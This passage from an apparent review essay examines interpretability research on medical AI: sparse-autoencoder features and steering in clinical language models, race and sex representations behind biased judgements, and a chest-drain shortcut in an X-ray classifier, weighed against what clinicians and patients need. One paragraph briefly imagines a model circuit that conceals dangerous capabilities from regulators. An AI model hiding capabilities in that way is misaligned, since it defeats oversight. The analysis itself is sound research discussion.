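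The model therefore appears to have computed a diagnosis before it produced its question, and the diagnosis affected the question. But this was one invented case with a textbook presentation, and attribution graphs often fail. The experiment doesn't show how often the model works this way, or whether changing such features would improve the diagnosis of real patients.

### Disease categories in eleven language models

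Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for something broader, a direction for each major category of disease. They studied eleven open-weights models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They labelled each of 8,617 discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when patients leave hospital, by the International Classification of Diseases chapter of its main diagnosis. These chapters group diagnoses into categories such as circulatory and respiratory disease. The labels came from the codes that professional coders routinely assign after each hospital stay.

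For each of 17 chapters, they averaged the SAE features active in its notes, subtracted the average for all other notes, and converted the difference back into a direction in activation space. They chose the directions using half of the notes and measured the results on the other half, which came from different patients.

Information about the chapter was easy to find in the Qwen models, where the best single features separated a chapter's notes from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92, depending on the model. Only two or three of the ten best features for a chapter were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", so most responded to more than the name of a disease. On average, fewer than one of the ten was active on notes from the neighbouring chapter.

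To test whether the directions affect the output, the team asked each model to choose the right chapter from the 17 and added that chapter's direction to the model's activations. This raised the probability of the right answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the five Qwen models and by less than 2 points in the six Gemma models.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all eleven models use these directions, but their results support this much better for the Qwen models than for the Gemma models. In three Gemma models, either the confidence interval included zero or random directions of the same size did about as well. Even for Qwen, adding a direction shows only that a model can respond to it, since the addition might activate a normally dormant pathway. Subtracting the directions lowered the probability of the right answer. This is better evidence, although subtracting a fixed amount is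 not the same as removing what the model had computed.

The study also found that information can be easy to read from a model's activations at depths where steering has little effect. In Qwen3-8B-Base, steering at the most effective depth could move the probability of the right answer by 0.283. At other depths, where the chapter was almost equally easy to read, steering moved it by only 0.022. An engineer who intervened where the probe was most accurate could easily choose a layer where the intervention does almost nothing.

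In another experiment, three models wrote a diagnosis for each of 1,624 discharge summaries while the team kept adding the direction for the correct chapter. The share of answers in the correct chapter rose by 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points. Adding random directions did not help, and adding directions for the wrong chapter made the answers worse.

This improvement was measured on patients' data, but a hospital could not count on getting it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest choosing the direction by the department where the model is used. In their experiment, the direction was right for every patient. But a heart ward also treats people whose main problem is in the lungs, and for them the direction would push the model towards the wrong chapter. An answer could also count as correct if it named the wrong disease from the right chapter. Doctors write discharge summaries after they have made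 the diagnosis, so the gain might not carry over to patients who have just arrived.

A simpler method, which doesn't require access to the activations, may work as well. When the team added a sentence to the prompt telling the models they were specialists in the relevant field, accuracy at choosing the chapter rose by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points. This was a different task, so the figures are not directly comparable.

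### A chest-tube feature and other features for images

MAIRA-2 is a language model that drafts the findings section of a radiology report from chest X-rays and accompanying text. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on its middle layer and had GPT-4o label the features. One of the clearest labels was "Descriptions of findings related to chest tube placement or removal". An engineer studying the drain shortcut in this model could start with that feature.

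Bouzid and colleagues checked the labels by having a language model predict from each one whether the feature would be active on new examples. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of active examples the model found with the share of its positive predictions that were right. The chest-tube label scored 0.96, but only 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, which they give as the level for guessing.

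The team also gave GPT-4o only text, because they doubted that it could read chest X-rays reliably. The chest-tube feature might therefore respond to a tube in the image, to a mention of a tube in an earlier report, or to both. Only a feature that responds to the image could be part of a shortcut like the one in the 2019 study. An engineer could test this by showing the model images with and without a tube while keeping the text the same.

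Bouzid and colleagues then tried to control the reports by amplifying one feature at a time. They hoped this could eventually stop the model from inventing text, such as a note that somebody had telephoned a doctor. They tested a set of highly interpretable features on 7,906 X-ray studies and used a language model to compare the reports before and after amplification. About 35% of the reports did not change. The feature that most often produced the intended change and no other did so in only 11.3% of reports. Overall, unintended changes were more common than intended ones.

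Some of these changes would matter to a patient. One original report described a drainage tube on the right side of the chest and no pneumothorax. The team amplified a feature whose label was about reporting findings immediately by telephone. The new report described a small pneumothorax on the right and fluid on the left, and did not mention a telephone call. Radiologists do telephone colleagues about urgent findings, so the feature may partly represent urgency, but one report isn't enough to establish that. The experiment shows that features can affect what MAIRA-2 writes, but their labels are a poor guide to the effect.

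Other work on medical images mainly shows what information is present in the models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) studied foundation models, which turn an image into a vector that other programs can use for many tasks. In the best case, ten SAE features preserved 87.8% of the performance on a later task. According to Bouzid and colleagues, Le and colleagues trained an SAE on a model of pathology images and confirmed by inspection that several features matched recognisable tissue structures.

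In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), Abdulaal and colleagues describe features for bowel obstruction, body piercings and X-rays with inverted colours. Another feature responds to X-rays of women with no detected disease. If this description is right, the feature combines sex with health, so switching it off to remove the influence of sex might also change how the model handles X-rays of healthy women.

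### Where a model represents a patient's sex

When researchers asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to invent a patient with multiple sclerosis, it described a woman 94% of the time. About 76% of real patients in the United States are women. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to find where the model represents the patient's sex. They took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied it onto the last part of the disease's name in a middle layer. This did not work at normal strength, but at double strength every invented patient was a man.

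The model's activations for some disease names also encode the patient's sex. Only 8% of the colon cancer patients the model described were women. When the team copied in the unamplified activation for "preeclampsia", which only women can have, the share rose to 96%.

Race was harder to locate than sex. Patching a single layer changed it less reliably, and patching eleven neighbouring layers at once worked best. This suggests that the model spreads information about race more widely than information about sex.

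Ahsan and colleagues then used hospital notes on 1,000 women with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. After removing words that revealed the patient's sex, they patched in either "Female" or "Male". The share of patients the model judged to be at risk was 3.5 percentage points higher with "Female" than with "Male". In a similar test, the share was 8.25 points higher with "Black" than with "White", though this difference varied considerably with the wording of the question.

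These experiments show that information about sex and race is present in the model and can change a clinical judgement. The patched activations were at double strength, so the percentages don't measure how much either characteristic affects the model in ordinary use. The model's judgements did shift in the same direction when the prompt stated the patient's sex or race. Not every such difference is an error, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women. Ahsan and colleagues did not try to remove the influence of either characteristic.

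### Attempts to remove the influence of race

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for racial bias in two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe to predict whether a patient was Black or white from the SAE features of the patient's discharge summary. In both models, the most predictive feature was one for references to African Americans. On its own, it had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The feature was also active on words about cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds, which suggests that the models had learned a stigmatising association.

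The features' existing labels were of limited use because they came from general text. In the smaller model, a feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on text about heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels from clinical notes.

To test whether the race feature affects the output, they amplified it while the models read 500 hospital notes and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. They prompted the models to state the patient's race and then give their reasons, and none of the reasons mentioned race.

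Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by switching the feature off. They first asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and compared the results with those from a prompt that warned against stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition and model | No change | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2 billion parameters | 88% | 64% | 46% |
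| High blood pressure in pregnancy, 2 billion | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, 9 billion | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching the feature off had the larger effect each time. Ahsan and Wallace count a lower share as better, which is reasonable when the share starts so high, but the target should be the share among real patients.

The method had much less effect on more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each hospital note, one calling the patient African-American and the other white, and asked the model whether the note suggested a particular condition. They also used 100 written cases of patients in pain, all of whom should receive medication. In all five tests, the patient's race made a statistically significant difference to how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no".

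They then switched off every feature whose label concerned race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. It narrowed the gap between Black and white patients in only two of the five tests. In the test on fibroids, for example, the gap fell by 0.05 logits, from 0.51. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four tests, but over-corrected in the test on cocaine abuse.

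The amplification experiment shows that a strong enough signal along the race feature can change an answer, but the removal experiment shows that bias on realistic tasks hardly depended on the features the team had found. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases the models may spread information about race widely and mix it with clinical concepts. Alternatively, the SAEs may have missed some of the information, as SAEs seem to have done in Google DeepMind's tests on harmful requests. Either way, a hospital that switched off a model's race features could not assume that race no longer affected the model's answers.

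The results come from two small models and one hospital's records. Larger models may represent race differently, so a developer would have to repeat the tests on the model a hospital intends to use.

### A proposal for clinical software

Metzger and colleagues propose using SAEs to check the language models that advise clinicians. Their paper is a viewpoint and reports no experiment of its own. In their main example, a model recommends treatment for a patient with acute heart failure. Alongside the recommendation, the software would show which features were active, such as those for fluid in the lung tissue, an enlarged heart, and Xarelto, a drug that prevents blood clots. The display could be part of the patient's electronic record or a separate program for auditing the model in depth.

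Metzger and colleagues write that such a display might suggest how a model could fail, but would not show that a recommendation was correct or safe. They also suggest using SAEs after an error. If a model recommended an unsafe drug, the features might help show whether it had ignored an allergy in the patient's record or relied on a misleading association from its training data.

The studies of race give some support to this use. Ahsan and Wallace found that the race feature responded to words about cocaine and prison, which gave them a specific bias to test for. The models' stated reasons would not have revealed it. Metzger and colleagues also cite a study of medical coding in which SAEs explained a model's codes better than an attention-based method, which had highlighted irrelevant words.

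There is less support for letting physicians amplify chosen features so that a model follows a guideline or their own preferences, which Metzger and colleagues also suggest. They expect this to give more control than a prompt. Amplifying features in MAIRA-2 often changed unrelated findings, however, so a physician who amplified a feature for heart failure might also alter what the model said about the patient's lungs. On the realistic tasks in Ahsan and Wallace's study, an instruction in the prompt reduced bias more than switching features off.

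Many patients would also be harder to describe than the one in the example. Metzger and colleagues point out that different diseases can look alike, the same disease can look different in different people, and patients often have several diseases at once. For such patients, a short list of active features might fit more than one account of how the model reached its advice.

### Tests with clinicians

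An explanation of this kind is useful in clinical practice only if it helps clinicians notice when a model is wrong. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used clinical raters, but tested whether activations could predict which answers the raters would prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about muscles, bones and joints as a specialist in the field, as a specialist in another field, and with no assigned role. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student then made 228 judgements comparing pairs of answers, without knowing which was which.

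The raters were predicted to prefer the answer during which the direction for musculoskeletal disease had been more active. This was right in 56% of all pairs, which could easily be chance, and in 76% of the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activation. When neither answer came from a specialist in the wrong field, the prediction did no better than guessing, so the activations may mostly have shown when an answer was off topic. The raters saw only the answers, so the study didn't test whether seeing the activations would have helped them judge an answer or catch a mistake.

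Bouzid and colleagues used a language model to judge the altered reports, and both studies of race measured only the models' outputs. All three studies used stored records or written cases, not a system that clinicians were using to treat patients. Fuellen and colleagues consider how understanding the way language models work could help clinicians interpret the models' answers, but they did not test this with clinicians and present their examples as hypotheses for future user studies.

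The trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model, would be a good pattern for such a study. Researchers could give one group of clinicians the model's answers and accuracy figures, and give a second group the same material plus the features that affected each answer. If the second group overruled more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones, the features would have helped.

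## Compare mechanistic explanations with each clinical demand

None of these studies of medical models tested whether clinicians treat patients better when they know a model's mechanism. For now, we can only estimate the value of that knowledge by asking what each person needs to know and how much of it a mechanism would supply. The answers vary a good deal even within a single case.

### One patient and one disputed flag

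Two days ago a doctor inserted a chest drain to treat a man's collapsed lung. If the lung has re-expanded, his doctors may be able to remove the drain. The X-ray network gives today's image a pneumothorax score of 0.82, above the hospital's threshold of 0.5, but the radiologist sees no lung edge and thinks the lung is fully expanded.

Suppose the developer has found and tested a drain direction in the network. An engineer replaces this image's activation along that direction with the average from images without a drain, and the score falls to 0.31. When she changes the activation along random directions by the same amount, the score moves by at most 0.02. She concludes that the network would not have flagged the image without its response to the drain.

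The developer now has a fault to repair, though one image doesn't show how common it is. The radiologist has a reason to give the flag little weight, but no new evidence that the lung has expanded. She has to get that from the image and from examining the patient. The man may be glad to hear why the computer and the radiologist disagreed, but he mainly wants to know whether it is safe to take the drain out and what will happen if the lung collapses again.

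Suppose the radiologist had deferred to the network, the drain had stayed in for another week, and the wound had become infected. Investigators could use the engineer's result to show that the flag was poor evidence, but they would still have to find out whether anyone had warned the radiologist about drains.

Who benefits also depends on when the swap is run. If the hospital's software ran it automatically, the radiologist would have the result before she decided. If an engineer ran it by hand a week later, only the developer and the investigators would benefit. Even they would need the original image and the exact version of the network that read it, because rerunning the swap on an updated version would explain a different network.

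So the same finding differs in value among the four people. This fits *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022), which treats explainability as relative to context, audience and purpose.

### When a cause bears on a justification

A radiologist may use a network's flag as a reason for a decision, and how good a reason it is depends on what causes the network to flag images. Mechanisms are therefore relevant to justifying the decision, despite the objection that they provide causes while clinicians and patients ask for reasons.

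Suppose that before seeing the flag she thinks there is a 20% chance that the lung is still partly collapsed. If the network flags 90% of lungs that are still collapsed and 10% of lungs that have re-expanded, the flag should raise her estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If the network responds to drains, and so also flags 80% of re-expanded lungs with a drain in place, the flag should raise it only to

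(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 22%

Philosophers call this kind of fact an undercutting defeater. It removes the support that a piece of evidence seemed to give, without supporting the opposite conclusion. The radiologist could also get the 80% from a table of results for patients with drains, if someone had thought to make one.

Knowing the cause of the score can also strengthen a justification if it directs the radiologist to a lung edge she had missed. Once she has seen the edge herself, the justification no longer depends on what caused the score.

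Mechanistic explanation also matters little when a system gives reasons that a doctor can check for herself. Zohny (2025), in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, distinguishes mechanistic transparency, which he thinks is relevant to developers and regulators, from reasoning transparency, which he thinks is relevant to clinicians and patients. His example of reasoning transparency is AMIE, a Google system for clinical conversations that writes out its reasoning and cites guidelines for its recommendations. In a blinded study with simulated patients, 89% to 93% of its treatment recommendations agreed with guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care physicians.

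Zohny warns that some of AMIE's reasoning may be a justification composed after the fact, and suggests giving more weight to the citations, because a doctor can verify them. This is good advice for judging a single recommendation, but it doesn't help predict when the next one will be unsound, and guidelines don't cover every patient.

We also can't determine from a model's mechanism whether it ought to behave as it does. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One conceals dangerous capabilities from regulators, and another protects the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from a user with sharp chest pain and difficulty breathing, and sends them to emergency care. An analyst might label all three deceptive. The reasons for removing the first and keeping the other two are ethical, and include what the user has a right to know.

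### From the model to this patient

Another objection is that a general account of a model may not explain its output for a particular patient. A finding that drains usually raise the score leaves open whether the drain made the difference for this man. The engineer can answer that by testing his image, and the same test can give different results for other patients:

| Patient | Original score | Score after the engineer changes the drain signal | Would the flag change? |
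|---|---|---|---|
| Drain in place, lung expanded | 0.82 | 0.31, with the signal removed | Yes, it would disappear |
| Drain in place, lung edge visible | 0.97 | 0.74, with the signal removed | No |
| No drain, faint lung edge | 0.42 | 0.88, with the signal added | Yes, it would appear |

A radiologist who knew only that the network responds to drains might dismiss the flags for both patients with drains. That would be a mistake for the patient with a visible lung edge, whose image the network would have flagged even without the drain. Accuracy figures for patients with drains would not distinguish the two cases either, so a test of the individual case can add information that the general account and the statistics lack.

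But the score of 0.74 comes from an altered network that nobody has validated. Before a radiologist relied on such scores, the hospital would have to check them against patients whose condition was known. Without that check, the test shows what the flag depended on, but not how likely the lung is to have collapsed.

The patient without a drain faces the greatest risk, because the network missed an untreated pneumothorax. The drain direction was inactive, so a list of active features would not have included drains. Adding the drain signal shows that the network would have flagged a patient with the same faint edge and a drain. To explain why the edge alone raised the score so little, the engineer would still have to trace how the network processes lung edges.

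### Experts' understanding and users' trust

Williams and colleagues, citing Chalmers, distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and count mechanistic interpretability among the latter. They don't claim that patients and clinicians gain nothing from it, though a reader might infer this. Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy (2026) say in *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems* that mechanistic findings are hard to communicate to clinicians, auditors and regulators, but they did not test this.

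Kästner and Crook suggest that users could benefit from mechanistic work without understanding the mechanism, because lay people's trust in a technology often rests on the belief that "someone, somewhere understands the system deeply". The man with the drain probably can't explain how an X-ray machine works, and doesn't need to. Kästner and Crook think that only mechanistic work could give experts the understanding of complex AI systems that would support such trust.

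This is a good reply, but trust of this kind is only as well founded as the experts' actual knowledge. People can believe that experts understand a system when no one does, and at present no one has a complete account of any large network. The experts' knowledge also has to reach the people who use the system.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, describe a friend of one of them whose cancer was gone after gruelling chemotherapy. A machine learning system then predicted that another round would make the cancer much less likely to return. The staff pressed her to accept, but could not tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, what factors it had used or when anyone had last evaluated it. An engineer may have known all of this, but that did not help her weigh the benefit against more weeks of misery.

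Theunissen and Browning argue that hospitals need an institutional explanation, an account from the people who designed and deployed a system of why clinicians should rely on it. For the X-ray network, it would have to cover:

- what the developers designed the network to do, and how radiologists took part in the design
- how it performed at this hospital, with this hospital's patients and equipment
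- the value judgements in the design, such as the choice of threshold
- the cases in which a radiologist should be more sceptical
- when someone will next audit the network, and what would lead the hospital to replace it
- what a radiologist can tell a patient about all this

They compare accuracy scores and heatmaps to a surgical consent form. Following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, they point out that patients accept the form because they already trust the training, certification and oversight of surgeons, and that the form would not create that trust by itself. The comparison fits heatmaps well but accuracy scores less well, since an independent trial can give a radiologist reason to rely on a system even if she distrusts the company that made it.

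Their argument is about post hoc explanations, but it also shows a limit of mechanistic ones. In the pneumonia case, a list of the most predictive factors would have correctly included asthma but left the doctors as puzzled as before. They needed to know that the predictions depended on patients receiving the usual care, which was intensive for those with asthma. A trace of the network's internal steps would also have left this out, because the hospital's admission practice was not part of the network. Theunissen and Browning conclude that engineers and clinicians have to work out together, on site, which patterns a system has learned and how to apply its output.

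Mechanistic research can contribute to an institutional explanation. For example, an engineer finds the drain direction, a radiologist explains why drains and pneumothorax occur together, and the hospital warns in its instructions that, if the drain is still in place, a flag is weak evidence that the lung has failed to re-expand. A radiologist who reads the warning needs to know who tested the claim, on how many images and for which version of the network, but she doesn't need to know what a direction in activation space is.

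The warning would also need a date. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although no one had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when little else was known. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and medical knowledge had changed, and the original justification no longer held. A finding about a drain direction can also become outdated, for example when the developer retrains the network.

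### What a finding loses in translation

The engineer found that replacing one component of an activation vector lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.31. She might tell the radiologist that the network would probably not have flagged the image if it hadn't responded to the drain. This leaves out the layer, the replacement value and the comparison with random directions, but it wouldn't mislead the radiologist.

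The radiologist might then tell the patient, "The computer was looking at the tube, not at your lung." This is easier to understand, but nobody has established it. The engineer showed that the flag depended on the drain, but the lung may also have influenced the score. If the patient believed the network ignored lungs, he might distrust a correct flag after the drain was removed. "The computer probably wouldn't have flagged your X-ray without the tube" is just as easy to understand, and the evidence supports it.

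Some of the loss occurs earlier, when the engineer names the direction. Suppose the engineer labels it "chest drain", but it also responds to feeding tubes. A radiologist who had heard only about drains would not think to discount a flag for a patient with a feeding tube, however carefully the label was explained.

Mattioli and Pelillo report Staffan Norell's view that a medical explanation should be simple, plausible, and suited to the complexity of what doctors observe. They also warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can produce misplaced confidence. One way to check a translation is therefore to ask what the listener expects after hearing it. If the radiologist expects the flag to disappear once the drain is out and the lung stays expanded, the next X-ray will show whether she is right.

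*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* observes that doctors already work with the best available explanation that fits the evidence, not a perfect one. This is a reasonable standard for what a translation can leave out, but a riskier one for what it can get wrong, because a doctor who has made a mistaken diagnosis will often notice that the patient isn't improving, but may never learn that an account of a model was wrong.

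### The demands one by one

The demands differ widely in how much of them a mechanistic account could meet:

| Demand | Help from a mechanistic account | What else people need |
|---|---|---|
| Error and bias | Substantial, since it can expose a shortcut and suggest a repair | Results for each group of patients, before and after the repair |
| Conflicting advice | Substantial if a tested result for this patient arrives in time | Clinical evidence, and the system's accuracy in similar cases |
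| Allocation | Partial, since it can expose an irrelevant influence | A public rule, reasons for it and a way to appeal |
| Why this diagnosis or treatment? | Small, unless the patient suspects a fault in the system | Evidence for the diagnosis and against the alternatives |
| Informed consent | Small, unless it reveals a weakness that affects the risks | The risks, benefits and alternatives, and the part AI played |
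| Contesting a decision | Small, though it may support a complaint | Notice that AI was involved, and a prompt independent review |
| Responsibility | Partial, since it covers one step in how the harm came about | Records of what people knew, checked and decided |

Mechanistic work is most clearly useful for detecting error and bias, because developers need to know the causes and have the skills to investigate them. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, show how it could lead to a repair in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They distinguish representing a concept from relying on it. A network may need to represent drains, for instance to report them, without letting them affect the pneumothorax score. During training, their method penalizes any effect that an unwanted concept has on the output. On CheXpert, a public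 collection of chest X-rays, they used a sparse autoencoder to identify misleading concepts automatically. The retrained model reached the highest attainable accuracy for the group of patients on which it had been least accurate, though they had deliberately confounded the data set.

Repairing a network by penalising what a probe detects can make that probe unreliable for checking the repair, because the concept may move to a different direction or remain in a non-linear form that the probe misses. In most of the settings that Fel and colleagues tried, a newly trained probe could find the concept again. A developer who used only the old probe might wrongly believe that the network no longer represented drains.

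Developers can also test for shortcuts without looking inside the network. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that a classifier trained on CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without them. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a classifier that did about as well on images without chest tubes as on the rest, while the AUC of other models fell by 5.3% to 8.8%. Such comparisons need drain labels, which CheXpert lacks. For *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, researchers trained a drain classifier on a labelled subset, applied it to the whole collection and kept only its most confident predictions. But that classifier had an AUC of only 0.84 on a test of 60 images.

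The two approaches work best together. Mattioli and Pelillo describe Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's view that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence of both a mechanism and a statistical dependence. On this view, the network's developer should show that the drain direction raises the score and that patients with and without drains get different results. Showing both matters because the mechanism's effect may be too small to matter, and the difference in results may have another cause, such as better labels for patients with drains.

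When a clinician disagrees with the network, she can use a mechanistic result to judge whether the flag deserves a second look. That is close to what critical engagement requires, but the hospital would need a validated direction, software that tests each image in seconds, and evidence that radiologists make better decisions with the result. Hospitals should not assume that decisions will improve, because explanations did little to help clinicians against a biased model in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. Until such evidence exists, it is safer to settle the disagreement with a warning about drains and a second radiologist.

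For allocation, Rueda and colleagues cite a definition of explainability as the ability to understand and evaluate a machine's internal mechanism "in human terms". A mechanistic account fits this definition better than a heatmap does. It could show that a network for ranking transplant patients had inferred their ethnicity and used it to rank them. But finding no such influence would be weak reassurance, because current methods miss a good deal. Even a complete account would not show that the ranking rule was fair. A simple published score is better on both counts, because anyone can see what it includes and argue about the weights.

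Patients who ask about a diagnosis usually want the clinical evidence, which the radiologist can explain without describing the network's internal steps. Even a patient who suspected bias would learn more from the model's results for patients like him than from a description of its features, unless engineers had found a feature that clearly affected such patients.

Consent also depends indirectly on mechanistic work. If the doctors had recommended another week with the drain because of the flag, they should have told the man that flags are unreliable while a drain is in place. He could have understood this without hearing how the developer discovered it.

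A known fault could strengthen a patient's complaint about a decision, but only if the patient knows that AI played a part. Theunissen and Browning point out that doctors are unlikely to discuss a triage system with the patients whose treatment depends on it.

Responsibility depends on what people knew as well as on what happened inside the network. If the developer's records showed that its engineers had found the drain direction in March, before the man's infection in June, the investigators would want to know whom it had told in between. A developer that studies its model's mechanism therefore takes on a duty to warn hospitals about what it finds. That duty might tempt it not to look, so regulators would also have to ask what it could have discovered with reasonable effort.
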